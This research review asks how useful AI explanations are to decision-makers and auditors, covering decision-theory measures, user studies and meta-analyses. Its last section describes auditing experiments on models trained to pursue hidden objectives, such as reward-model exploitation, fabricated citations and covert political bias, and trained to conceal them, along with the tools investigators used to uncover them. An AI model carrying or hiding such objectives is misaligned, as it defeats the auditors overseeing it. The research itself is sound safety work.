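The first tool carries 0.275 bits about whether the model relies on postcode and the cautious one 0.269, yet the cautious tool is worth more to an auditor for whom the two mistakes are equally bad. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) describes signals that are worth more than a rival for some decision even though they carry less information for every possible set of starting probabilities.

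### The theoretic, human-complementary and behavioural values

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025, revised 2026) apply this theory to explanations of AI models. They object that researchers usually judge explanations by properties such as faithfulness, which are only loosely connected to what people use explanations for. They cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions. They argue that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves the expected result of some decision. To apply this standard, an evaluator has to specify the possible truths, the available actions, the payoff of each action under each truth, and the probabilities.

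They define three values. The theoretic value is the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees the details of each case, minus that of one who knows only the general odds. It depends on the decision, not on any particular explanation. If it is small, knowing the details of a case hardly helps anyone decide, so a better explanation of those details won't help much either.

The human-complementary value measures how much of this potential people are not yet using. The evaluator collects the decisions people make without the explanation and gives them to the ideal reasoner as a signal. The value is how much the ideal reasoner gains by seeing the full details instead. The same method can score a single explanation by measuring how much it adds to the decisions people already make. An explanation scores zero if it only repeats what they had already taken into account, so the method tests for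 predictable explanations, using payoffs instead of bits.

The behavioural value of an explanation is the average score of people who receive it minus the average score of people who don't, and it can be negative. A randomised experiment is the preferred way to measure it.

Their medical example shows how the first two values work together. A doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The score is 1 if the biopsy finds the disease, 0 if it finds nothing, and 0.5 if the doctor orders no biopsy. On a set of hospital records with chest X-rays, the theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of the baseline score, so there was something for an explanation to help with. But LIME, SHAP and two methods that show the doctor a similar patient all captured only a small part of it by themselves, and none added much to the doctors' decisions. (Guo and colleagues generated those decisions with rules applied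 to radiologists' reports, so no doctor took part.)

The human-complementary value also helps in choosing models. A companion paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), found that AI models improved joint decisions more when they had more information that people weren't already using.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues treat an explanation as something computed from the model's input and prediction, and prove that it has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both.

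The proof applies Blackwell's comparison in both directions. Someone with the input and the prediction can compute the explanation, and someone with all three can discard the explanation. Each signal is a garbling of the other, so they have the same value in every decision. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people an explanation is assuming that those people are not ideal reasoners.

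Some people extract only part of the information in the inputs, and they may find an explanation, such as the note tracing R17 to the postcode, easier to use than the inputs themselves. Others have the right beliefs but often fail to choose the best action. An explanation can help them judge whether the model's prediction is correct, and so when to adopt it.

The third group don't know how either the inputs or the predictions relate to the truth. They have no grounds for judging an explanation, so it helps them only if it explicitly includes the relevant probability, such as a 70% chance that a prediction is right. A list of important words or features wouldn't give them that probability.

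### When the unknown is the model

In the medical example, the model is fixed and the doctor is unsure about the patient. The proposition no longer applies in general when the uncertainty is about the model itself, as it is for an auditor.

Suppose two lenders give the same applicant a score of 580 and refuse the loan. One deducted 40 points for postcode, the other 40 for length of residence. The input and output are identical, but the true explanations differ. The auditor therefore can't compute the explanation from the input and output, and the proof fails at its first step. If the auditor can learn nothing from refusals and application files about which lenders use postcode, the theoretic value as Guo and colleagues define it is zero, although the first tool's explanation has a value of 0.4. The theoretic value was meant to be an upper limit, but it isn't one here. It would be if the auditor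 had the complete model.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyses an audit of this kind. A company keeps its model secret, and the auditor submits cases and receives a decision and an explanation for each. The analysis assumes that the explanations are truthful. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to some feature, meaning that two cases which differ only in that feature can get different decisions. One of the paper's examples is home postcode, which stands in for race in loan decisions.

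An overseer who sees only decisions can test whether a model uses postcode by submitting random pairs of applicants that differ only in postcode. If the decision changes in 1% of pairs, she needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing a change. If she also gets counterfactual explanations, which show the nearest applicant who would get the opposite decision, she needs only one query, provided she knows the model is linear. A linear model has a flat boundary between refusals and approvals, and the shortest path from an applicant to that boundary is perpendicular to it. The difference between the applicant and the nearest counterfactual is therefore proportional to the model's weights, so if their postcodes differ, the model uses postcode.

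Other explanations help less. In the worst case, anchors (rules that cover a region where the decision stays the same) add nothing to a linear model's predictions, although typical anchors reduced the number of queries in experiments. When the explanation is the path a case took through a decision tree, the worst-case number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

Research on stealing models also suggests that an explanation is not redundant for an auditor if it helps a competitor copy the model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that gradients reveal a secret model with far fewer queries than predictions do. A survey, *SoK* (2026), reports that a copy of one small image classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for predictions alone.

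Yadav and colleagues prove that an auditor with enough time could learn from a model's decisions alone whether it is sensitive to postcode. Explanations reduce the number of queries she needs for this. But the model's decisions may never be enough to answer questions about its training or internal workings, and for those she would need privileged information.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues recalculated the results of two well-known experiments. In the first, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for correct answers. The conditions differed in the help participants got from a simple linear model, which got 87% of the reviews right.

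| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the model, without showing whether each weight was positive or negative. Seeing it without the model's prediction improved participants' accuracy only slightly.

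Guo and colleagues estimate the behavioural value, measured in accuracy, at 0.10 for the heatmap, 0.08 for the similar reviews, and 0.07 for a heatmap that shaded words at random. The random shading contained no information about the review or the model, yet it produced most of the benefit of the real heatmap.

Agreement with the model probably explains this. Participants agreed with its prediction 73.4% of the time when they saw random shading and 78.7% of the time when they saw the real heatmap. Lai and Tan found that both made people follow the model more than showing the prediction alone did. The model was right 87% of the time, far more often than the participants, so following it more often raised their accuracy. If people with the real heatmap had picked at random which 78.7% of predictions to follow, they would have been right 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2% of the time. They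 were right 72.5% of the time, so very little of their accuracy came from knowing when to disagree.

The statement of accuracy was the most useful addition, even though participants saw the same sentence with every review. From it they learned that the model deserved more trust than they had been giving it, though they learned nothing about any particular review. Guo and colleagues make the general point that a signal containing little information about the case can still be valuable if it helps people make better use of the information they already have. However, the participants weren't reasoning very carefully about the number. When Lai and Tan falsely told participants that the model was only 50% accurate, they still did better than people who saw no figure. The effect disappeared when the statement added that 50% meant the model was right 5 times out of 10.

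A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't show that an explanation informed anyone. To test whether it did, a study needs a control that looks like the explanation but has no content, which this study had. It also needs cases where following the model is a bad policy.

### Reviews of beer and books

The second experiment included more of those cases. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in earlier studies, including Lai and Tan's, the model alone did better than people with its help, so the best policy was to let the model decide alone. They chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition.

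Bansal and colleagues also used a stronger baseline, in which people saw the model's prediction and its confidence. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People in the baseline condition were right 89% of the time. When they also saw the words behind the prediction highlighted, they were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, even when an expert had written them.

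On beer reviews and logic questions, the explanations for the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews they improved accuracy even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the model less.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of reviews and found behavioural values between −0.02 and 0.01. They also found that every explanation had a human-complementary value of about zero, except highlighting the evidence for the predicted answer in book reviews. They argue that anyone who had made this calculation beforehand would have expected the explanations to fail.

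This is a good argument for testing people without explanations first, since doing so takes few resources and can rule out an experiment that cannot succeed. It is less impressive as a prediction, because it came after the results were known. The measure also can't predict effects like the random heatmap's, which contained no information people could use.

Both reanalyses score decisions by accuracy, which weights the two kinds of mistake equally. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for an overseer whose main job is to catch the model's errors.

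### An audit for toxic training data

Guo and colleagues' last test is the closest to an audit. They trained two language models on internet comments, one on toxic comments and one on the rest. For each new comment, they picked one of the models at random and had it continue the text. The judge had to decide which model had been picked, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The explanation listed one to five of the most important sparse autoencoder features, each with a short description.

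A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human judge, so no people took part. The same model had also written the descriptions of the features.

For an ideal reasoner, the explanation's value rose as it listed more features, up to three, and then levelled off. Those three features alone provided about 96% of the theoretical value. Qwen's accuracy gains were much smaller and kept growing after the third feature.

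| Features listed | Gain in Qwen's accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Guo and colleagues infer that Qwen was failing to use information it had, and suggest training as a remedy. Their comparison with the ideal reasoner is a little unfair, because the ideal reasoner knows from labelled examples how often each group of explanations goes with each model, whereas Qwen was shown one case at a time without those statistics. Qwen was close to the third kind of reader they describe, who lacks the background knowledge to judge an explanation. A table of how often each feature appears in the two models might help an auditor more than training would.

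The proposition fails here for the same reason as in the lending audit. Because the researchers picked the model at random, the original comment contains no information about which one they picked. The continuation does contain some, and the features may contain more because they describe that model's activations. Guo and colleagues nevertheless keep the input as their benchmark. Their estimation method groups the inputs separately for each kind of explanation and prediction, so the benchmark already includes what the explanation reveals. The reported values therefore don't show how much an ideal reasoner would gain from the features after reading both the comment and the continuation, which an auditor deciding whether to buy the tool would want to know.

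A gain of 0.04 could still matter, because an auditor can examine one model on many inputs. Suppose a judge who would otherwise be guessing is right 54% of the time on each comment. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 comments would be right about 79% of the time. Real errors would probably share causes, so the true figure would be lower.

### When nobody knows the payoffs

The lending example assumed that approving a bad model does three times as much harm as suspending a clean one. Regulators seldom have such a number, and people who agree on the facts may disagree about it. Guo and colleagues mention that doctors weigh a missed illness differently in younger and older patients.

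Their answer is to evaluate the explanation for every possible payoff at once. When there are two possible truths, a choice between two actions depends on the probability at which the decision-maker switches from one action to the other. This threshold is 25% in the lending audit. More complicated payoffs are equivalent to weighted mixtures of such threshold decisions, so an evaluator can calculate an explanation's value at each threshold from 0 to 1. If one explanation does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is better in Blackwell's sense, and people can rank the two without agreeing on the payoffs.

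When neither explanation is better at every threshold, Guo and colleagues suggest comparing their lowest values across all thresholds. Over the full range, the lowest value is zero for every explanation, even a perfect one, because at each end one of the two mistakes does no harm and the decision-maker already knows what to do. The comparison becomes useful once the evaluator narrows the range. If everyone agrees that approving a bad model is between two and six times as bad as suspending a clean one, the first tool is worth at least 0.24 and the cautious tool at least 0.20, while "location" may be worth nothing.

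This deals with unknown payoffs, but the probabilities are often just as uncertain. An auditor who hasn't tested the tool on models she understands won't know that it names postcode for 80% of bad models and 10% of clean ones. Blackwell's comparison doesn't require knowing how common bad models are, but it does require those two rates.

### When the auditor doesn't yet know what to decide

The calculation also assumes that the auditor has listed the possible truths and her possible actions. Guo and colleagues maintain that any use of an explanation fits their framework if there is a true answer and someone is uncertain about it. In one of their examples, a researcher receives a payoff for correctly identifying which bias in the training data caused a model's bad behaviour. The researcher chooses from a set of possible biases, but in many audits nobody has written down such a set.

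*Value of Information: Four Examples*, on the forum LessWrong, raises the same difficulty about choosing a career. Decision analysis usually assumes a "small world", in which the model of the problem is complete. Finding out what the options are may be harder than picking one, and it is hard to predict what research will find before doing any.

Suppose the auditor in the lending example has a third option, settling the question by resubmitting applications with different postcodes. If testing a model this way carries a loss of 0.3, her best plan with the first tool is to approve the models the tool doesn't name and test those it does. Her expected loss is then 0.19, so the tool is worth 0.11. If testing carries a loss of only 0.1, she should test every model whatever the tool reports, and the explanation is worth nothing.

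Like the simulatability tests, this calculation leaves out whether the explanation would have made her suspect postcode in the first place. She can't assign a probability to a cause she hasn't thought of, or calculate in advance what learning about it would be worth.

The behavioural value is less vulnerable to this objection than the theoretic one. An experimenter who has planted a flaw in a model knows the right answer, even if the auditors don't know what to look for. The experimenter can give explanations to only some of the auditors and count how many in each group find the flaw.

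## Studies of people given accurate explanations

People sometimes respond to a reason without taking in what it says, so an explanation can change their decisions without informing them.

### Reasons that contain no reason

The best-known evidence comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The empty reason was true, but anyone could have predicted it, since people rarely want a copying machine for anything else.

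The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues conclude that people habitually grant requests that come with a reason, and consider what the reason says only when agreeing would take some effort.

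The evidence for this conclusion is weak because each group had only 15 or 16 people. Nine of 15 granted the small favour when given no reason, and 14 of 15 did when given the empty one. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, found in a study of 82 people that they complied less with one kind of reason than with another, so they must have taken in some of the content.

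Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in software. Thirty people used an app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got empty ones and ten got detailed ones. An empty explanation might be that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

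| Number of people, out of 10, who | No explanation | Empty | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they understood the algorithm after the empty explanations than after the detailed ones, but with groups of ten this could easily be chance. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so the detailed explanations described calculations that never took place. One of the empty explanations included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. Three people who rejected the salad mentioned this promise, and it may have persuaded some of those who chose the salad.

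Poor explanations can also reduce trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to decide, with advice from an AI, whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

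An explanation with no useful content can therefore raise or lower trust. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews allowed this comparison because it included a random heatmap.

### Three causes of a null result

Many experiments find that a real explanation makes no difference. This can happen because the explanation contains nothing new, people fail to extract what it contains, or the task leaves no room to improve. The table gives an example of each from the lending audit.

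| Cause | Example | What a study needs in order to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | The auditor reads that late payments counted against the applicant | An estimate of how much better an ideal reasoner would decide with the explanation |
| Not extracted | She gets the whole formula but doesn't know that R17 comes from the postcode | The same estimate, and questions about what she learned |
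| No room | She has already tested the model and knows it uses postcode | Her accuracy without the explanation, and the best accuracy anyone could reach |

Each cause has a different remedy. If the explanation contained nothing new, the developers need a different explanation. If people failed to extract its content, a clearer display or some training might be enough. If people had no room to improve at the task, the result is weak evidence about the explanation, and the researchers need a different task. A study can also miss a real benefit because it is too small.

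### Apartment prices and a model in full view

The most careful experiments on fully accurate explanations are the four reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which had 3,800 online participants in total and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model simple enough to show in full. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

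Some participants saw this formula, while others saw only the model's predictions. A second version of the model used eight features instead of two, again with or without a visible formula. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments, so the groups differed almost only in what they could see of the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were divided among these four groups and a fifth that had no model. For each apartment, those with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the predictions much better than the other three groups, by about 0.9 standard deviations as calculated from the reported statistics. They had learned something about the model, whereas GPT-4's explanations hardly helped Hong and Roth's volunteers predict its answers.

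The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, far too high, because it added the full amount for every bathroom however few bedrooms there were. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Judging by the published tables, they stayed about $37,000 closer to the model's prediction on average, or 0.19 standard deviations. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what people commonly expect a visible formula to do. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, found the same effect, at about 0.34 standard deviations.

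In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were busy with the formula were overlooking the odd mix of rooms. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing half of the participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula did worse again, by about 0.36 standard deviations, but there was no significant difference among those who did get it.

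These experiments can separate the causes better than most. The task left room for improvement. One real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, the model overpriced it by more than $400,000, and people without a model made smaller errors on it than people with one. The formula also gave people new information, and they learned enough from it to predict the model's output. They seem to have gone wrong by paying less attention to the apartment itself. They couldn't learn from the formula what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment, so they had to notice the problem and use their own judgement.

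On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to copy the model. But those who saw the two-feature formula followed their model no more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. The explanation may have lacked information they needed, since a formula doesn't show how accurate its predictions are.

People who saw the eight-feature formula were worse at predicting the model than the other three groups, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, but it appeared in both of the first two experiments. For these readers, a complete and true account of the model was less useful than a few examples of its predictions. An auditor given a 400-term formula would presumably find the model even harder to predict.

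### Fraud analysts at an online shop

The apartment experiments used members of the public with no professional experience of the task. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used three professional fraud analysts to test explanations of a model that a large online retailer was already using. The model scores each order's fraud risk, and analysts review the orders with middling scores.

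The analysts judged 1,300 past orders. At first they saw only the details of each order, then also the model's score, and finally also the six features that contributed most to the score. Three methods produced these lists of features: LIME, a version of SHAP for decision trees, and TreeInterpreter, which also divides a tree model's score among its inputs.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a more realistic version of the experiment, with the same analysts but orders they had not seen. Half of the orders in the first study were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the second, as in the analysts' real work. The analysts could now pass a doubtful order to a senior colleague. The second study also included two kinds of fake explanation, which listed either random features or irrelevant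 ones such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

The second study measured the cost of mistakes as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. It assumed that approving a fraudulent order costs three times the order's value and that rejecting a genuine one costs 0.8 times its value. The times in the last column include ten minutes for each order that went to a senior colleague.

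| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Seconds per order, first study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per order, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 10.0% | 65.6 |
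| With random features | – | – | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first study, explanations seemed to restore much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score. But none of the explanations was significantly better than the score alone, even at the study's lenient 10% significance level.

In the second study, the explanations didn't reduce losses, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones. The analysts could tell something was wrong with the fakes, because they rated the quality of the information much lower. Real explanations made the analysts more confident but not more accurate. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME.

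Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model was picking up the same signals as the analysts, so the analysts learned nothing useful from the explanations. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The comparison with fake explanations shows that the content of the real ones made no measurable difference, but this could also be because the analysts failed to use useful content. Guo and colleagues' later method, which measures what an ideal reasoner could add to people's unaided decisions, might have distinguished these two possibilities.

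In the first study, one feature appeared in LIME's list for 89.7% of orders, whereas TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45.3%. LIME's explanations were therefore fairly generic, and the analysts rated it below the other two methods for helping them decide faster. The rest of each list could still vary, so this shows only that LIME's explanations were less informative.

It is harder to know how much an explanation could have improved the analysts' decisions. They missed at least half of the fraud in every condition of the second study, which leaves plenty of room for improvement in principle. But senior colleagues often settle doubtful cases by contacting the customer, so some of the information the analysts needed may not have been on the screen, in which case no explanation of the score could have supplied it.

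The samples were also small, with about 75 fraudulent orders in each condition of the second study. The analysts caught 49% of these orders with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. A drop of that size would matter a great deal to a retailer, but it could be chance. Both studies also introduced explanations last, so any effect they had is mixed with the effects of practice and fatigue. The analysts may have learned to ignore the explanations.

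### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI.

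This average can't separate the three causes, because it mixes good explanations with poor ones and easy tasks with hard ones. Another result in the same paper is relevant to how much room there is to improve. People working with an AI tended to beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better at the task, but they usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at detecting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, as in Lai and Tan's experiment, an explanation could have helped just by persuading people to copy the AI.

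*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find the experiments and extract the data. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, includes only generative AI, such as chatbots, and overlaps very little with the earlier set. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Unlike in the earlier analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

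That is the best evidence so far in favour of explanations, but it doesn't show that they caused the gain. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as having better AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these comparisons as exploratory. The gain is measured against people who had no AI, so it could come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation.

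Even if the explanations did help, people may not have learned anything about the model from them. A chatbot's explanation of a diagnosis is usually about the patient's symptoms. That can help a doctor decide, but it would be of little use to an auditor who wants to know how the chatbot reached its diagnosis.

### Recent studies of advice and of professionals

Ideally, an explanation should help people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) tested both in an experiment that added prose explanations to an AI's advice. When the advice was correct, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, the share who overrode it fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be chance. According to the paper, these results do not show that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect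 advice, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between the two.

Most of the wrong advice went uncorrected, so there was room to improve. The percentages alone don't show whether the explanations of wrong advice contained flaws that a careful reader could have found. To separate the first two causes, researchers would have to check for such flaws, for example by giving the same explanations to experts with unlimited time.

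Experts don't necessarily gain more from explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed four datasets that included explanations, with 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. In one dataset, experienced dermatologists were no more accurate when the AI explained its advice than when it only gave the advice. Combining judgements that people and the AI had made independently raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, so higher accuracy was possible on the doctors' task. However, combined judgements can draw on knowledge that no single doctor has, so this doesn't prove that a better explanation could have made any one of them more accurate.

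In nearly all these experiments, people were deciding about an apartment, an order or a patient, and used the model only for advice. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) includes a small study that is closer to an audit. People read explanations of a hate-speech detector's predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings agreed well with a measured unfairness score for each prediction for some explanation methods, including occlusion, which removes parts of the input to see how the output changes.

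This result is encouraging because the question was about the model, and the text alone can't fully answer it. However, the study compared explanations with one another, so it shows which kinds were more useful but not how much they added to what people could have guessed from the text and the prediction. For example, people might suspect bias when a comment mentions race, even before they read an explanation, much as an auditor might suspect that postcode influenced any refusal from a poor neighbourhood.

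## Studies of auditors who use interpretability tools

People in the hate-speech study knew they were looking for racial bias. An auditor often starts without such a hint. She may not know, for example, that a lender's model might use postcodes. Auditing tests recreate this situation. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then count how often investigators who don't know what it is find it with different tools.

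Samuel Marks and colleagues published the original exercise in 2025. They used a version of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits the errors of reward models, the software that scores a language model's answers during training. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the model was first trained on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study, which listed 52 things that all reward models wrongly favour. Some were harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as not advising people to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective.

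People can't repeat an auditing test once they know the answer. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human auditors with AI agents, language models that use tools over many steps. Researchers can restart the agents from scratch as often as they like, but results from one target model are weak evidence of which tools work in general.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model invents citations when asked for sources about AI safety. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. The main results all come from versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B.

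The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two strengths of concealment training. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. The milder training used example replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger training also penalised replies that did.

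The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model; newer models are more capable. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour. Each tool had 16 runs on each target, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

Several of the tools need no access to the target's internals. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues a piece of text outside any conversation. Each of these also had an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote and ran 20 or 100 varied prompts. Petri, an automated auditing program, supplied summaries of the 50 conversations in which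 it rated the target's behaviour most worrying or strange.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri's summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five of the tools in the table use the target's internals. Steering towards honesty, the worst tool in the table, adds a fixed pattern to the activations that should make the target more honest. A second kind of steering pushes the target towards confessing. The other three are sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which shows what words the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer.

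The effect of these five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. With the milder concealment training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for targets that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for targets that had learned from conversations. With the stronger concealment training, investigators did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them. Activation oracles and steering towards confession worked best of the five, but less well than the assisted tools.

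Some tools helped much more on particular targets than they did on average. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. In the version that learned from documents and had milder concealment training, an investigator that could only chat with the target found this bias in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with assisted prefilling or text completion. The autoencoder's labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government systems, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until it found the bias.

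Simulatability gain doesn't measure this kind of benefit. The labels suggested a subject to the investigator, which then got its proof by asking questions. They didn't prove anything about the target or even show which way it leaned. A vague description can therefore be useful early in an audit, when the auditor doesn't yet know what to test, even if it would be nearly useless as a final explanation.

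The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sparse autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens. The investigator could get their output only for activations from 50 fixed prompts, such as a question about the model's goals, and not for its own conversations. The oracle also always answered the same default question. These limits may be partly why none of the three tools helped with the target that flatters Anthropic's researchers, which behaves normally until it talks to one. Assisted user sampling found the flattery in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the target and 14 of 16 for another. This method has the target write as a user, and the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

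### Why good evidence did not always help

Running a full investigation for every version of a tool would have been too expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' output separately. In one test, a language model guessed the behaviour from the output. In another, a judge that already knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They offer three explanations for it. Several of their examples involve Petri or text completion, which don't read activations, but an investigator could make the same mistakes with any tool.

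Investigators never used text completion, a useful tool, in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With document-trained targets, investigators given the unassisted tool succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the assisted version reliably revealed. They used prefilling, but often badly, starting the target's reply with words it would probably have produced anyway. The helper model fixed much of this by writing varied prompts, which suggests that the tools themselves were good enough.

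Noisy output also drew investigators away from methods that would have worked. Those who read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with no extra tool. In half of these runs, investigators used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself. Petri's standard scenarios are largely about opportunities for serious sabotage, so they suited some behaviours much better than others. The summaries helped when the target deferred to users even when they were wrong (41 of 64 runs succeeded, compared with 17 without the summaries), but success fell from 60 runs to 37 when the target withheld information from people who might harm animals.

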